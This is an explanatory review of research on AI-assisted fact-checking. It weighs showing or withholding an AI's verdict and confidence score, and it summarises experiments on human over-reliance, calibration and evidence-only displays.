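# Showing or withholding an AI's verdict and confidence in human fact-checking

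## The fact-checking task and what an AI assistant can show

In AI-assisted fact-checking, an AI system helps a person decide whether a statement is true. The system first searches the web, selects relevant passages and usually reaches its own conclusion. The person then makes the final decision.

Designers of such a system have to choose how much of its work to show the checker. They can show only the sources, or add the AI's reasoning, its verdict (the label it gives the statement, such as "accurate" or "inaccurate") and a confidence score, which is a number or word meant to show how likely the verdict is to be right. They can also withhold some of this until the checker has given an answer. These choices affect how often checkers reach the right answer, and in particular how often they notice that the AI is wrong.

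Much of the recent work concerns statements written by an AI. The checker reads a question put to a chatbot, the chatbot's answer, and one target sentence from that answer, then judges whether the sentence is accurate. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) collected 1,918 such sentences from real conversations with Google's Gemini in late 2023 and early 2024 for *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study that supplies much of the evidence on what to display. In their illustration, a user asks why some lakes are green, and the checker has to judge the sentence "These elements act as fertilizers for algae." The checker must read the rest of the answer to learn that the elements are phosphorus and nitrogen.

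A sentence in this study counts as accurate only if every factual claim in it is accurate, and a claim counts as accurate if no reputable evidence contradicts it. Checkers could also answer "unsupported" or "disputed", which the researchers counted as "inaccurate" in scoring. They scored each answer against a reference label, the majority view of three people with special training in fact-checking. The checkers were paid participants recruited through the website Prolific and had no such training.

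### Why people make these judgments

Developers need correct labels to measure how often a model gets its facts wrong. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, had three professional annotators check 1,913 claims from AI answers to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. Each judgment took about three minutes, even though the researchers had already gathered candidate web pages, and the three judgments on each claim cost about $7.50 in total. Roughly one in five of the claims that the annotators could settle was false, though the answers came from models that are now old. For another 29% of all the claims, the pages did not provide enough evidence to decide.

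People also check automatic fact-checkers. In the audit for *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), two annotators used search results to judge 300 claims without seeing the automatic labels. Where they agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of the "supported" labels from one automatic method, VeriScore, but only 65% of its "unsupported" labels. Hiding the labels makes sense in an audit, because annotators who rely on a label cannot test it.

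Developers also use human ratings to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they adjust a model towards answers that people rate highly, so checkers who pass plausible falsehoods push the model towards producing more of them. Jain and colleagues worry most about models that become too capable for people to judge. Sophie Bridgers, one of the study's two lead authors, explains in the talk *Scalable Oversight* that the team began with facts because fact-checking is already hard for people, but the right answer is less a matter of opinion than which of two replies someone prefers.

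An older reason for checking facts is to catch mistakes before publication. *The Future of Truth* went through five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes, but still appeared in May 2026 with 26 faulty quotations. In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, Rosenbaum (2026) recalls that crude AI inventions, such as dead links and false reference numbers, were easy to catch, but some errors that read smoothly got through.

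### One sentence, step by step

Jain and colleagues trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model, to check sentences in five steps, using demonstrations people had written in the same format. In their sample output, the model checks a sentence about the vitamin C in strawberries.

The assistant first splits the sentence into two claims, that strawberries are a source of vitamin C and that the amount is a significant part of the recommended daily value. It then searches the web with one query about strawberries and one about the recommended intake. A query returns around five results, each with a link and a short snippet of text. From the snippets, the assistant selects three quotations: a passage from a scientific article on berries, a statement from a health page that adults need 40 mg of vitamin C a day, and a US Department of Agriculture entry giving 58.8 mg per 100 g of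 raw strawberries. A separate program checks that each quotation appears word for word in the search results, which confirms that the quotation is real, but the website may still be wrong or irrelevant.

The assistant starts reasoning only at this point. For the second claim, it compares the 58.8 mg with the 40 mg and concludes that strawberries are a good source. It labels both claims "accurate", so the overall verdict is also "accurate". Finally, it produces a confidence score, which the screen shows as "high (95%)".

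The example also shows that what a checker learns can depend on which of these parts they read. The article on berries puts the vitamin C in fresh strawberries at 5 to 50 mg per 100 g. That whole range is below the government figure, and the low end is only an eighth of an adult's daily need. The assistant's reasoning on the second claim does not mention this, so only a checker who reads the quotations can find the discrepancy and decide whether it matters. The verdict probably still holds. In the full layout, the reasoning, verdict and score appear above the quotations, so anyone reading from the top sees the conclusion first.

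Because the output always has the same structure, the researchers could remove different parts of it for different groups. The evidence-only display had only the search results and quotations. The full display added the reasoning and the verdict, with or without the score. Other groups saw the verdict alone, search results alone, or two opposed outputs side by side, one arguing for "accurate" and the other for "inaccurate". All of these groups read warnings that the assistant could mislead. In the main comparison, only the evidence-only display significantly raised accuracy over working unaided.

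### Where the confidence score comes from

A language model can give different answers to the same question on different runs, and Jain and colleagues build their score from that variation. They run the assistant 50 times on each sentence and discard the runs that break the required format, which leaves about 33 on average. The most common verdict among those becomes the assistant's verdict, and its share becomes the confidence score:

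confidence = (valid runs that agree with the majority verdict) ÷ (all valid runs)

If 33 runs remain and 28 of them end in "accurate", the verdict is "accurate" and the score is 28/33, or about 85%. With only two possible verdicts, the score cannot fall below 50%, so a score of 55% means that the runs split almost evenly. The reasoning and quotations on the screen come from a single run, the one that a separate scoring model rates best among those that reached the majority verdict. The percentage therefore measures how consistent the verdict is across runs, not how good the displayed explanation is.

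Agreement between runs also doesn't guarantee truth, because a model can repeat the same mistake every time. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 50-run samples that 53 students had collected on hard multiple-choice science questions. With GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, at least 80% of the runs agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. A smaller model from the same family gave consistent answers less often and was about as accurate.

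A developer can also get a confidence number by asking the model how sure it is, or by taking the difference between the probabilities it assigns to the words "true" and "false". Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, found that the confidence a model states in words is systematically too high. They did better by combining the word probabilities with a test of whether the model's explanations stay consistent when it has to assume first that the claim is true and then that it is false. On a set of scientific claims, with Gemini 2.5 Pro, this cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from about 24 points to 13.

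A confidence score is calibrated when it matches actual accuracy, so that verdicts given at 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. The score in Jain and colleagues' study was fairly well calibrated. The AI was right on 60.5% of the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, compared with 87.7% of the whole set. But even with a calibrated score, the checker cannot tell from the score which verdicts are wrong.

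A system can also use the score for confidence-based routing, in which it accepts the AI's verdict when confidence is high and sends the remaining cases to people. Jain and colleagues had this arrangement in mind, so the checkers in their main comparison of displays saw only sentences on which the AI's confidence was 75% or less. Their results on displays therefore apply mainly to cases where the AI is unsure.

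### Relying too much and too little

Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong. The same data can look alarming or harmless depending on how experimenters measure it. Many studies report how often people accept wrong output. Jain and colleagues call it over-reliance only if people with the assistant do worse than people without it on the cases the AI gets wrong.

Suppose the AI mislabels 100 sentences, and checkers misjudge 40 of them both with and without the assistant. A study that measures over-reliance by acceptance rate would report 40%, while one with an unaided control group would report none, because people made as many mistakes on their own. The control group matters because the sentences the AI gets wrong tend to be hard for people too. Jain and colleagues' unaided checkers were right on 71.3% of the doubtful sentences that the AI had judged correctly, but on only 61.5%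 of those it had misjudged.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on many kinds of AI-assisted decisions and found no agreed measure of appropriate reliance. Ten looked only at whether the final decision followed right or wrong advice. Another ten used a finer method. They recorded each person's own answer before showing the AI's, then counted how often people who started out right resisted bad advice and how often people who started out wrong accepted a good correction. In all, 20 of the 22 collected an initial human answer in at least some trials. This makes reliance easier to measure, but it means that much of the evidence comes from people who had committed to an answer before they saw any advice, and whether fact-checkers should have to do that is disputed.

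Under-reliance is the failure to benefit from the AI when it is right. Jain and colleagues count every mistake a checker makes on a sentence the AI judged correctly as under-reliance, so the benchmark is 100% accuracy on those sentences. This is a much harsher standard than the one they apply to over-reliance, where the benchmark is an unaided person. No display they tested reached 100%.

Complementarity means that people and AI together are more accurate than either alone. Some of the experiments that *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) discusses use a lower standard, testing only whether people do better with the AI than without it. The gap between these standards is large when the AI is the better checker. In Jain and colleagues' first experiment, unaided individuals scored 75.1% and the AI scored 87.7%. An assistant that raised people's score to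 82% would have helped them considerably, but they would have scored higher still by accepting every AI verdict.

### Splitting accuracy in two

How often people agree with the AI is a poor guide to how accurate they are. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an extreme case in which an AI judges three sentences, two of them correctly, and a checker accepts two of the three verdicts. The checker's accuracy is 100% if they override the wrong verdict, but 33.3% if they override a correct one. The AI's accuracy and the rate of agreement are the same in both cases.

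It is more informative to separate the cases the AI gets right from those it gets wrong. Write p for the share of cases the AI gets right. Then, for any display,

accuracy = p × (accuracy when the AI is right) + (1 − p) × (accuracy when the AI is wrong)

The formula also covers displays that hide the verdict, because the system still produces one, which the researchers can look up. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the AI can reach a wrong verdict from good quotations, and that a checker who sees only the quotations may then be helped by them in a case that the analysis classifies as "AI wrong".

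An invented example shows what the overall figure can hide. It compares two displays over 1,000 sentences, with an AI that is right 80% of the time (p = 0.8).

| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI is right | 90% | 82% |
| Accuracy when the AI is wrong | 30% | 60% |
| Overall accuracy | 78% | 77.6% |
| AI errors caught | 60 of 200 | 120 of 200 |
| Correct verdicts wrongly rejected | 80 of 800 | 144 of 800 |

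For display A the sum is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30 = 78, and for display B it is 0.8 × 82 + 0.2 × 60 = 77.6. An experiment that reported only these totals would show almost no difference, yet people using display B catch twice as many of the AI's errors and reject 64 more correct verdicts per 1,000 claims. Which display is better depends on how harmful a missed error is compared with a false alarm, and on the AI's accuracy, p. If p fell below about 79%, display B would also have the higher total.

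Researchers and designers disagree about which display to build. Some would show the evidence and withhold the verdict, so that checkers have to draw their own conclusions from the sources. Others would show the verdict, preferably with a confidence score, because it is useful information when the AI is right more often than the checker. Others would reveal the verdict only after checkers have recorded an answer, which they may then revise.

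## The case for showing evidence and withholding the verdict

People who would withhold the verdict argue that sources help a checker decide whether a statement is true. A verdict raises a different question, whether the AI is right, which a busy checker can settle by simply agreeing.

The fullest statement of the position is Miller's (2023) *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, which concerns AI tools for decisions such as medical diagnosis. It proposes "evaluative AI", in which a tool gives evidence for and against each option the user is considering but does not recommend one. Miller introduces the idea with two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you what you should decide, confident or not, and then justifies it. Prudence asks what you are inclined to do and gives you the evidence on both sides. In an audience of more than 100 people at a talk, only three preferred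 Bluster. This is weak evidence, since it shows only which friend people preferred from a description. Miller expects real users to like evaluative tools less than ordinary ones, because they demand more effort.

### Miller's argument

Miller first argues that opening with a recommendation reduces users' control, because it determines which option they examine. The explanation that follows mostly supports that option. Users who disagree can ask why another option is worse, but the tool gives no reasons why that other option might be right. Miller therefore regards such explanations as a form of persuasion.

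A recommendation also changes what people reason about. A doctor who has only the patient's symptoms forms hypotheses about the disease and looks for evidence on each. Once an AI has produced a diagnosis, the doctor also has to work out why the system gave it and whether its reasoning is sound. Most explanations of AI output help with this second task. In the earlier example of the green lakes, a checker who reads "inaccurate" at the top of the screen may start looking for a mistake in the AI's reasoning instead of finding out whether phosphorus feeds algae.

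Miller relies on Klein and colleagues' research on experts, who use intuition to narrow the field to a few likely options and then look for evidence for and against each one in turn. Poor decisions often come from fixation, in which people settle on one hypothesis and search only for support. Miller thinks a recommendation encourages fixation. If it does, a tool should drop the recommendation, give evidence for and against every serious option, and let the user choose which options to explore.

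Miller illustrates this with a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. It narrows seven possible conditions to three without ranking them. A doctor who selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, learns that the lesion's position, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support the diagnosis, and that its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. The doctor can then do the same for the other two.

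The weakest part of this case is the claim that people who see a recommendation will not go on to test it. Miller cites Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists, which offers evidence both for and against that claim. Trainees who fixated on their first idea did badly, but those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The best were those who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. An AI's verdict could in principle serve as that first conclusion. Miller answers that ordinary tools rarely supply evidence against their own recommendation, and that users tend not to engage with explanations anyway. Experiments can settle whether people test a verdict when they also have the evidence.

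A factual sentence usually has two hypotheses, "accurate" and "inaccurate", so a strict version of evaluative AI would set out evidence for both. The evidence-only display that Jain and colleagues tested is simpler, because it shows the checker quotations without sorting them by which hypothesis they support. Both designs aim to get people to consider the evidence for themselves, and *Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking experiment, groups evaluative AI with other methods that encourage this.

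Miller limits the proposal to infrequent medium- and high-stakes decisions for which a person is accountable and has time to explore. An editor checking the quotations in a book before it goes to print fits this description well, and much better than an annotator who labels hundreds of sentences a week to evaluate a model. Miller accepts that recommendations may work best for decisions at scale, and also concedes that people who ignore recommendations and explanations may ignore evidence too.

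### Tests on house prices, incomes and word puzzles

*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reports the first controlled test, in which 302 people judged whether each of 12 houses had sold for a low, medium or high price, given six facts such as its age and location. One group also saw a simple statistical model's prediction and the model's evidence for it. A second group saw the same evidence without the prediction. The third group, which represented evaluative AI, saw the model's evidence for and against all three price levels, without a prediction.

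"Evidence" has a precise meaning here. For a hypothesis h (say, "low price") and a fact x about the house, the weight of evidence is

woe(h | x) = log [ P(x | h) ÷ P(x | not h) ]

If old houses are twice as common among cheap houses as among the rest, the ratio is 2, its logarithm is positive, and being old supports "low price". If they are half as common, the logarithm is negative and being old counts against "low price".

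The third group did best. Le and colleagues scored people with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability a person states and what turns out to be true, so that lower is better. The group with evidence on all three levels scored 0.27, against 0.29 for the group with the prediction and 0.30 for the group with evidence for one unnamed level. The first two differences are small but statistically significant. The differences in reliance are much larger:

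| Display | Agreed with the model when it was wrong | Disagreed with the model when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 74% | 18% |
| Evidence for the hidden prediction only | 54% | 41% |
| Evidence on all three price levels | 53% | 24% |

The middle row shows the risk of removing only the AI's label while keeping its one-sided reasoning on the screen. People in that group found the evidence hard to interpret without knowing what it was evidence for, and often relied on their own ideas about houses. They decided against correct predictions more than twice as often as people who could see the predictions.

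The experiment favoured caution, however, because Le and colleagues chose houses on which the model was wrong half the time. Withholding the prediction and showing evidence on every price level cut agreement with wrong predictions by about 21 percentage points and raised disagreement with right ones by about 7 points. If those changes held for an AI that was right 80% of the time, people would lose about 5 correct answers per 100 and gain at most 4. The actual gain would be smaller, since a person choosing among three price levels can reject a wrong prediction and still choose another wrong answer.

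*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) reports a less encouraging result from 375 people in Germany. Each person estimated how likely each of four individuals was to earn more than the median income, given 20 personal characteristics. Accurate estimates earned a bonus of up to £6. A control group had no AI, a second group saw the AI's estimate, a third saw the evidence on both sides, and a fourth saw both the estimate and the evidence. The fifth, evaluative group could open the evidence for and the evidence against by clicking two buttons.

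The evaluative group had the worst average Brier score, 0.230, compared with 0.200 for people working alone and 0.173 for people who saw only the AI's estimate. This ranking means little, because the differences were not significant and the scores were noisy, with only four estimates per person. People's use of the buttons is more informative. Only 57 of the 91 people in the evaluative group, or 63%, opened both sides every time. When Kornowicz asked people how they had decided, those without AI mentioned about three of the individuals' characteristics on average, while those in the evaluative group mentioned 1.6. Miller had hoped that people without a recommendation would think harder about the case itself, but these answers suggest that the evidence replaced some of that thinking.

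Two differences between the experiments could explain the conflict. Le and colleagues showed the evidence by default, whereas the evaluative group in Kornowicz's study had to ask for it. Kornowicz's model was also right on 15 of the 20 individuals, so people had fewer bad recommendations to reject.

A newer experiment suggests that overall accuracy may be the wrong measure for detecting an effect. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to decide whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. The AI's output was right 70% of the time. One group worked alone, one saw a recommendation, and one explored evidence without a recommendation. Two more groups saw a recommendation plus either an explanation or tools for exploring other interpretations. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

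Benk and Miller then separated two things that accuracy mixes together. Sensitivity is how well a person tells real themes from false ones. The criterion is how much evidence the person wants before answering "yes". They calculate the criterion as

c = −½ [ Z(hit rate) + Z(false alarm rate) ]

where the hit rate is the share of real themes a person accepts, the false alarm rate is the share of false themes they accept, and Z turns a rate into a position on the normal curve. Suppose one person accepts 69% of real themes and 31% of false ones, and another accepts 50% and 16%. Their sensitivity is equal, and if half the themes are real, they are right 69% and 67% of the time. But the second person has a higher criterion and makes a different kind of mistake, missing real themes more often and accepting false ones less often.

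All three groups that saw a recommendation had a significantly lower criterion than people working alone, by 0.19 to 0.34, but the group that saw evidence without a recommendation did not. Adding exploration tools to a recommendation did not remove this shift, which supports Miller's view that the recommendation itself should be removed. People who knew more about the task had better sensitivity but the same criterion as others.

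It is less clear whether the shift does harm. People working alone were very reluctant to accept a theme, with a criterion of about 1.16. The recommendations moved their criterion towards zero, the neutral point. In fact-checking, a lower threshold for calling a sentence accurate would let more falsehoods through, but it could help a checker who initially rejects far too many true sentences.

### The first test with a language model

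The evidence in these three experiments consists mostly of statistical weights or machine-made hints, which people cannot look up elsewhere. Fact-checking offers better evidence, because a quotation from a source exists whatever the AI concludes. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) was the first study to systematically compare such quotations with explanations written by a language model. It used GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time.

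Their 80 participants each judged 20 claims, half of them true. The claims came from a game in which people write statements based on Wikipedia in order to fool other players, so they were hard to judge unaided. Si and colleagues divided the participants into five groups of 16:

- The first group saw only the claim.
- The second also saw the ten most relevant paragraphs that a search system found in Wikipedia.
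- The third saw a short explanation by GPT-3.5, which stated whether the claim was true. GPT-3.5 had the same ten paragraphs to work from.
- The fourth saw two texts by GPT-3.5 side by side, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.
- The fifth saw both the paragraphs and the explanation.

The passages and the explanation raised overall accuracy by about the same amount, from 59% of claims judged correctly unaided to 73% with the passages and 74% with the explanation. People were also faster with the explanation, taking 1.0 minute per claim compared with 2.5 with the passages. The two differ in accuracy when the claims are split by whether GPT-3.5's verdict was right, which it was 78% of the time.

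| Display | Accuracy when GPT-3.5 was right | Accuracy when GPT-3.5 was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation with verdict | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

People shown a wrong explanation did much worse than people with no help, so this counts as over-reliance even by Jain and colleagues' strict definition. The passages did not have this effect. Participants who followed the explanations often said that the explanations looked convincing, especially when they included quotes, or that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic.

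Those who did resist a wrong explanation usually found the mistake inside it. In about 41% of such cases, they noticed that the explanation contradicted itself. For example, GPT-3.5 called false the true claim that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then reported that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and lies in a cemetery in the Bronx. Newer models are wrong less often and probably make fewer blunders of this kind, but people may find the remaining errors harder to spot.

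The display with arguments for both sides is the closest of the five to evaluative AI, and it removed the over-reliance. People were right on 56% of the claims that GPT-3.5 had misjudged, compared with 35% for the one-sided explanation. But accuracy on the other claims fell from 87% to 73%. Weighting the two figures by how often GPT-3.5 was right gives an overall accuracy of about 69%, lower than with either the passages or the one-sided explanation.

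A language model can argue well for something false. In one study, participants read GPT-3.5's arguments for and against claims, including the false claim that Joe Torre, a former manager of the New York Yankees, ranks third in baseball history with 2,326 wins. The argument against it correctly ranked him fifth, but the argument for it repeated "third" as though Wikipedia had confirmed it, and some participants believed that argument. People mostly chose whichever side seemed more persuasive. In about a quarter of cases, GPT-3.5 ignored the instruction to argue the opposite, so both sides reached the same answer and people followed it.

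Showing the passages together with the explanation did not help much either. Accuracy on the misjudged claims was 43%, not significantly better than with the explanation alone, and people took 2.7 minutes per claim. They seem to have read the passages, given the time they took and the reasons they gave, but many still accepted the wrong verdict. Si and colleagues concluded that when mistakes have serious consequences, people should read the passages themselves, even though it takes longer.

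People who read the passages were more confident than people who read only explanations, even when their judgments were wrong. The passages also helped much less when the search had missed some of the necessary evidence, which happened for nearly one claim in five. With 16 people per group, the study is too small to reliably detect modest differences between displays.

### Checking answers against a document

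Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, ran a larger experiment with 54 people per group. It was based on a common use of AI in research and law, in which a model reads a document and fills in a table of facts from it. Each participant checked 15 answers about three news articles on threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. About 30% of the answers were wrong, and the researchers had used a model to write these errors so that they would sound plausible. For example, one correct answer was that feeding predators reduced attacks on birds' nests from 53% to 22%, while the false version gave a 70% drop in predator sightings.

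One group checked the answers against the full article, the second saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and the third saw a language model's explanation. As in the study by Si and colleagues, overall accuracy was similar but the errors were very different.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per answer | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
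| Answers accepted as correct | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (approximate) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Right answers accepted (approximate) | 91% | 84% | 98% |

The last two rows are calculated from the rows above. If b is the share of wrong answers that people catch, and 30% of answers are wrong, then accuracy minus acceptance equals 0.6b − 0.3. For the group with explanations, this gives b = (0.808 − 0.865 + 0.3) ÷ 0.6, or about 40%. Irons and colleagues tested this directly and confirmed that this group caught significantly fewer errors than either of the others, but overall accuracy did not differ significantly.

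The group with explanations also trusted the AI that had written the answers more, at 5.4 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.1 and 4.3 in the other two groups. But they did not trust the explanations any more than the other groups trusted the articles or paragraphs.

The explanations in the experiment were less helpful than a real assistant's would be. Irons and colleagues told the model to justify each answer, so it usually defended the wrong ones too, although it sometimes objected. But they told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. An assistant that assessed the answers would have flagged many of the errors. The result is better evidence of how readily people accept a fluent defence of a mistake than of how well they would do with a competent AI checker.

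People who saw the paragraphs wrongly rejected about 16% of the right answers, compared with 9% for people with the full article. Irons and colleagues suspect that people reject an answer when three paragraphs are not enough to confirm it. People with the full article were also somewhat more accurate on answers that summarised or listed several points, though that difference was not significant.

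### The time it takes to read evidence

The most practical objection to withholding the verdict is that reading evidence takes longer. In Si and colleagues' study, the passages added a minute and a half per claim. In Benk and Miller's, people who explored evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who had only the recommendation. In Kornowicz's experiment, people took 52 to 57 seconds per estimate with every display that included evidence, and 41 seconds with the AI's estimate alone.

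At Si and colleagues' rates, one person would take about 42 hours to check 1,000 claims with the passages and 17 hours with the explanations. With the passages, the checker would catch about 42 more of GPT-3.5's 220 errors, but would also misjudge about 62 more of the 780 claims that GPT-3.5 got right. A publisher, who has more to lose from a missed error than from a false alarm, may find the passages worth the extra 25 hours. They look like a poor choice for a developer who wants the highest overall accuracy on a benchmark.

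The extra time people spend on evidence depends on how much there is to read. Si and colleagues showed ten paragraphs averaging 188 words each, so people had nearly 1,900 words per claim and must have skimmed them to finish in two and a half minutes. Irons and colleagues showed three paragraphs, and people took only about eight seconds longer per answer than with the explanations and 13 seconds less than with the full article. Le and colleagues found no difference in time between their displays. A designer who wants to save time can therefore try shortening the evidence before bringing back the verdict, although a shorter selection is more likely to leave out something important.

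Teams can also reduce the number of claims that people have to read about. Confidence-based routing limits the slower checking to fewer claims, and Miller's restriction to infrequent, important decisions serves the same purpose.

Slower checking is not necessarily more accurate, though. Across all of Si and colleagues' groups, the time people spent had almost no correlation with their accuracy.

### When the AI chooses the evidence

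Hiding the verdict does not remove the AI's influence if the AI chose what the checker reads. An assistant that has judged a claim accurate may have searched for and quoted passages that support that verdict. The checker then sees one-sided evidence without knowing that it is one-sided.

In Le and colleagues' experiment, for example, all the evidence for "medium" was positive for one house, and there was strong evidence against "high". Every participant chose "medium", but the correct answer was "high". Participants could also easily work out the hidden prediction by comparing the columns in the display, because the model predicts whichever price level has the greatest total weight of evidence when the levels are equally common, as they were in its training data. People who never saw the prediction still agreed with it on 53% of the houses it got wrong, although chance and shared misconceptions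 about houses must account for part of that.

Experiments with text give some reassurance that people can use retrieved passages well even when the AI is wrong. Irons and colleagues' search used the AI's answer as its query, so a wrong answer retrieved paragraphs that shared words with the error. People shown those paragraphs still caught about four in five wrong answers, although such a search should make errors easier to accept. They may have caught them because the search could only return real paragraphs from the article, and a paragraph about the right subject often contains the fact that exposes the mistake. In Si and colleagues' study, the search used only the claim, and people shown the passages did slightly better than unaided people even when GPT-3.5 was wrong.

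In both studies, however, a simple retrieval step supplied whole paragraphs. The assistant that Jain and colleagues built selects a few short quotations from web pages, which leaves much more room for a misleading choice. It checks the quotations word for word, but an accurate quotation can still mislead if it omits a qualification in the next sentence.

Designers can limit the steering by running the search before the model reaches a verdict, as Jain and colleagues' assistant does, or by searching separately for evidence on each side. Asking a model to argue both sides is riskier, since GPT-3.5 invented support for the false side. The simplest safeguard is a link to the full source. Irons and colleagues suggest giving users several kinds of supporting information to choose from, so that someone who finds three paragraphs too little can open the article.

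## The case for showing the verdict and its confidence

People who favor showing the verdict point out that it is useful information. If an AI is right about 80% of sentences, its label is evidence about the next sentence, just as a quotation is. A confidence score makes the label more useful because it separates verdicts that are almost always right from those that are close to a guess. On this view, a designer needs a good reason to hide both pieces of evidence from the person who has to decide.

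### Why free information should not hurt

A proof in decision theory supports this view. The statistician I. J. Good published the best-known version in 1967, and *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. The proof concerns someone who can either act now or first learn the answer to a question at no cost.

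The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz reduces the proof to one comparison. Someone who acts now has to pick a single act, and the best choice is the one with the highest value averaged over all the answers the question might have. Someone who learns the answer first can pick the best act for each answer. So

value of the best single act, averaged over the answers ≤ average, over the answers, of the value of the best act for each

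and learning first never lowers the expected result. At worst the answer changes nothing.

In an invented example, a checker has read the sources for 100 sentences, and each sentence seems 60% likely to be accurate. Answering "accurate" every time gets 60 right. An AI that is right 80% of the time on both accurate and inaccurate sentences correctly labels 48 of the 60 accurate ones and 32 of the 40 inaccurate ones, so a checker who follows it gets 80 right. If each sentence had seemed 90% likely to be accurate, the checker would get 90 right alone and 80 by following the AI. The verdicts wouldn't help this checker, but they would do no harm as long as the checker knew to ignore them.

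The guarantee covers only the average. In the first case, the checker now makes 32 corrections but misjudges 12 accurate sentences that answering "accurate" would have got right.

Good's proof applies to people who learn something for certain. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended it to people who revise their beliefs on uncertain information. Neither version covers people who handle the information badly or for whom getting it has some other drawback. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, says the standard reply to apparent exceptions is that learning has a hidden drawback in those cases.

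A fact-checker who sees "accurate, 95%" may stop reading and miss what the sources would have revealed. The proof compares evidence plus a verdict with the same evidence alone, so it does not support showing a verdict in place of the evidence. It also assumes that checkers weigh the verdict correctly and read just as carefully when they see it, and either assumption can fail.

People can give a verdict too much or too little weight. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models an error called correlation neglect, in which people treat the AI's advice as independent of what they already know, although both rest on shared evidence. Suppose a checker finds a claim in a Wikipedia article, and an AI that relied on the same article agrees with it. The checker still has only one source but may feel as sure as if there were two.

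A verdict also helps less when the AI's information overlaps with the person's. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, the AI's value to a person is what it adds to that person's own information, so an AI that becomes more accurate only on cases the person already judges well does not become more helpful. An experiment in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) supports this. People improved more over their unaided performance when the AI's predictions contained more information that they lacked.

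*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses the theory to measure what a display could achieve at best. It calculates how well an ideal reasoner would do by choosing, case by case, between the person's answer and the AI's, then subtracts how well the reasoner would do by always following whichever of the two is better overall. The difference is the most that people can gain from combining the two answers. If it is close to zero, no display can make the pair much more accurate than the better of the two alone.

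### Speed, openness and the better judge

A verdict also saves time, as the earlier comparison of passages with GPT-3.5's explanations showed. A confidence score can help a checker move quickly through sentences on which the AI is nearly certain and read more on the rest. This is an advantage only if the confident verdicts are more reliable, so this case depends on good calibration.

Another reason to show the verdict is openness, which can help when the AI's evidence is one-sided. A checker who sees the verdict knows which way the system leaned and can look for evidence it might have left out. Over time, checkers can also learn how often the AI is wrong and on what sort of claim, if someone tells them the right answers.

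The last reason is that the AI may be the better judge, as it was by more than 12 points in the Google DeepMind experiment. Hiding the verdict then makes the weaker judge redo the stronger one's work. But if the AI is the better judge, it is unclear why a person should make the decision, so a good test of this position has to include letting the AI decide alone.

### A test with 3,501 people

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) ran such a test in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* and revised their analysis in August 2026. They took 41,969 statements from FEVEROUS, a database of statements that annotators wrote from Wikipedia text and tables and other annotators labelled as true or false. About 65% were true. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was among the best models available in mid-2024, and it had no access to the web.

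The researchers asked GPT-4o whether each statement was true or false, compared the probabilities it assigned to the two words, and calibrated the resulting probability of "true" against the known answers. Participants saw this single number, which served as both a verdict and a confidence score, along with a link to a Google search on the statement's subject. They answered by setting a slider to the probability that the statement was true, and anything above 50% counted as "true".

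The researchers recruited all participants on Prolific, aiming for a sample that matched US adults in age, sex and ethnicity. In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each with the AI's number always on the screen. In the second, 2,000 other people judged 40 statements each, eight under each of five arrangements, in random order. People earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance at $20 that rose with the accuracy of their probabilities. The researchers told them that the AI's probabilities were calibrated and checked that they understood. After each statement, people learned the right answer.

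The first stage served to measure one curve, V(x), which is the share of statements that people judge correctly when the AI's stated probability of "true" is x. Agarwal and colleagues call this a sufficient statistic, because it is all they need to know about people in order to predict how any arrangement will perform. A designer who knows the curve has three options for each statement. The system can label it "true", which is right with probability x, or label it "false", which is right with probability 1 − x, or pass it to a person along with the number. The best achievable accuracy at x is

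W(x) = max { V(x), x, 1 − x }

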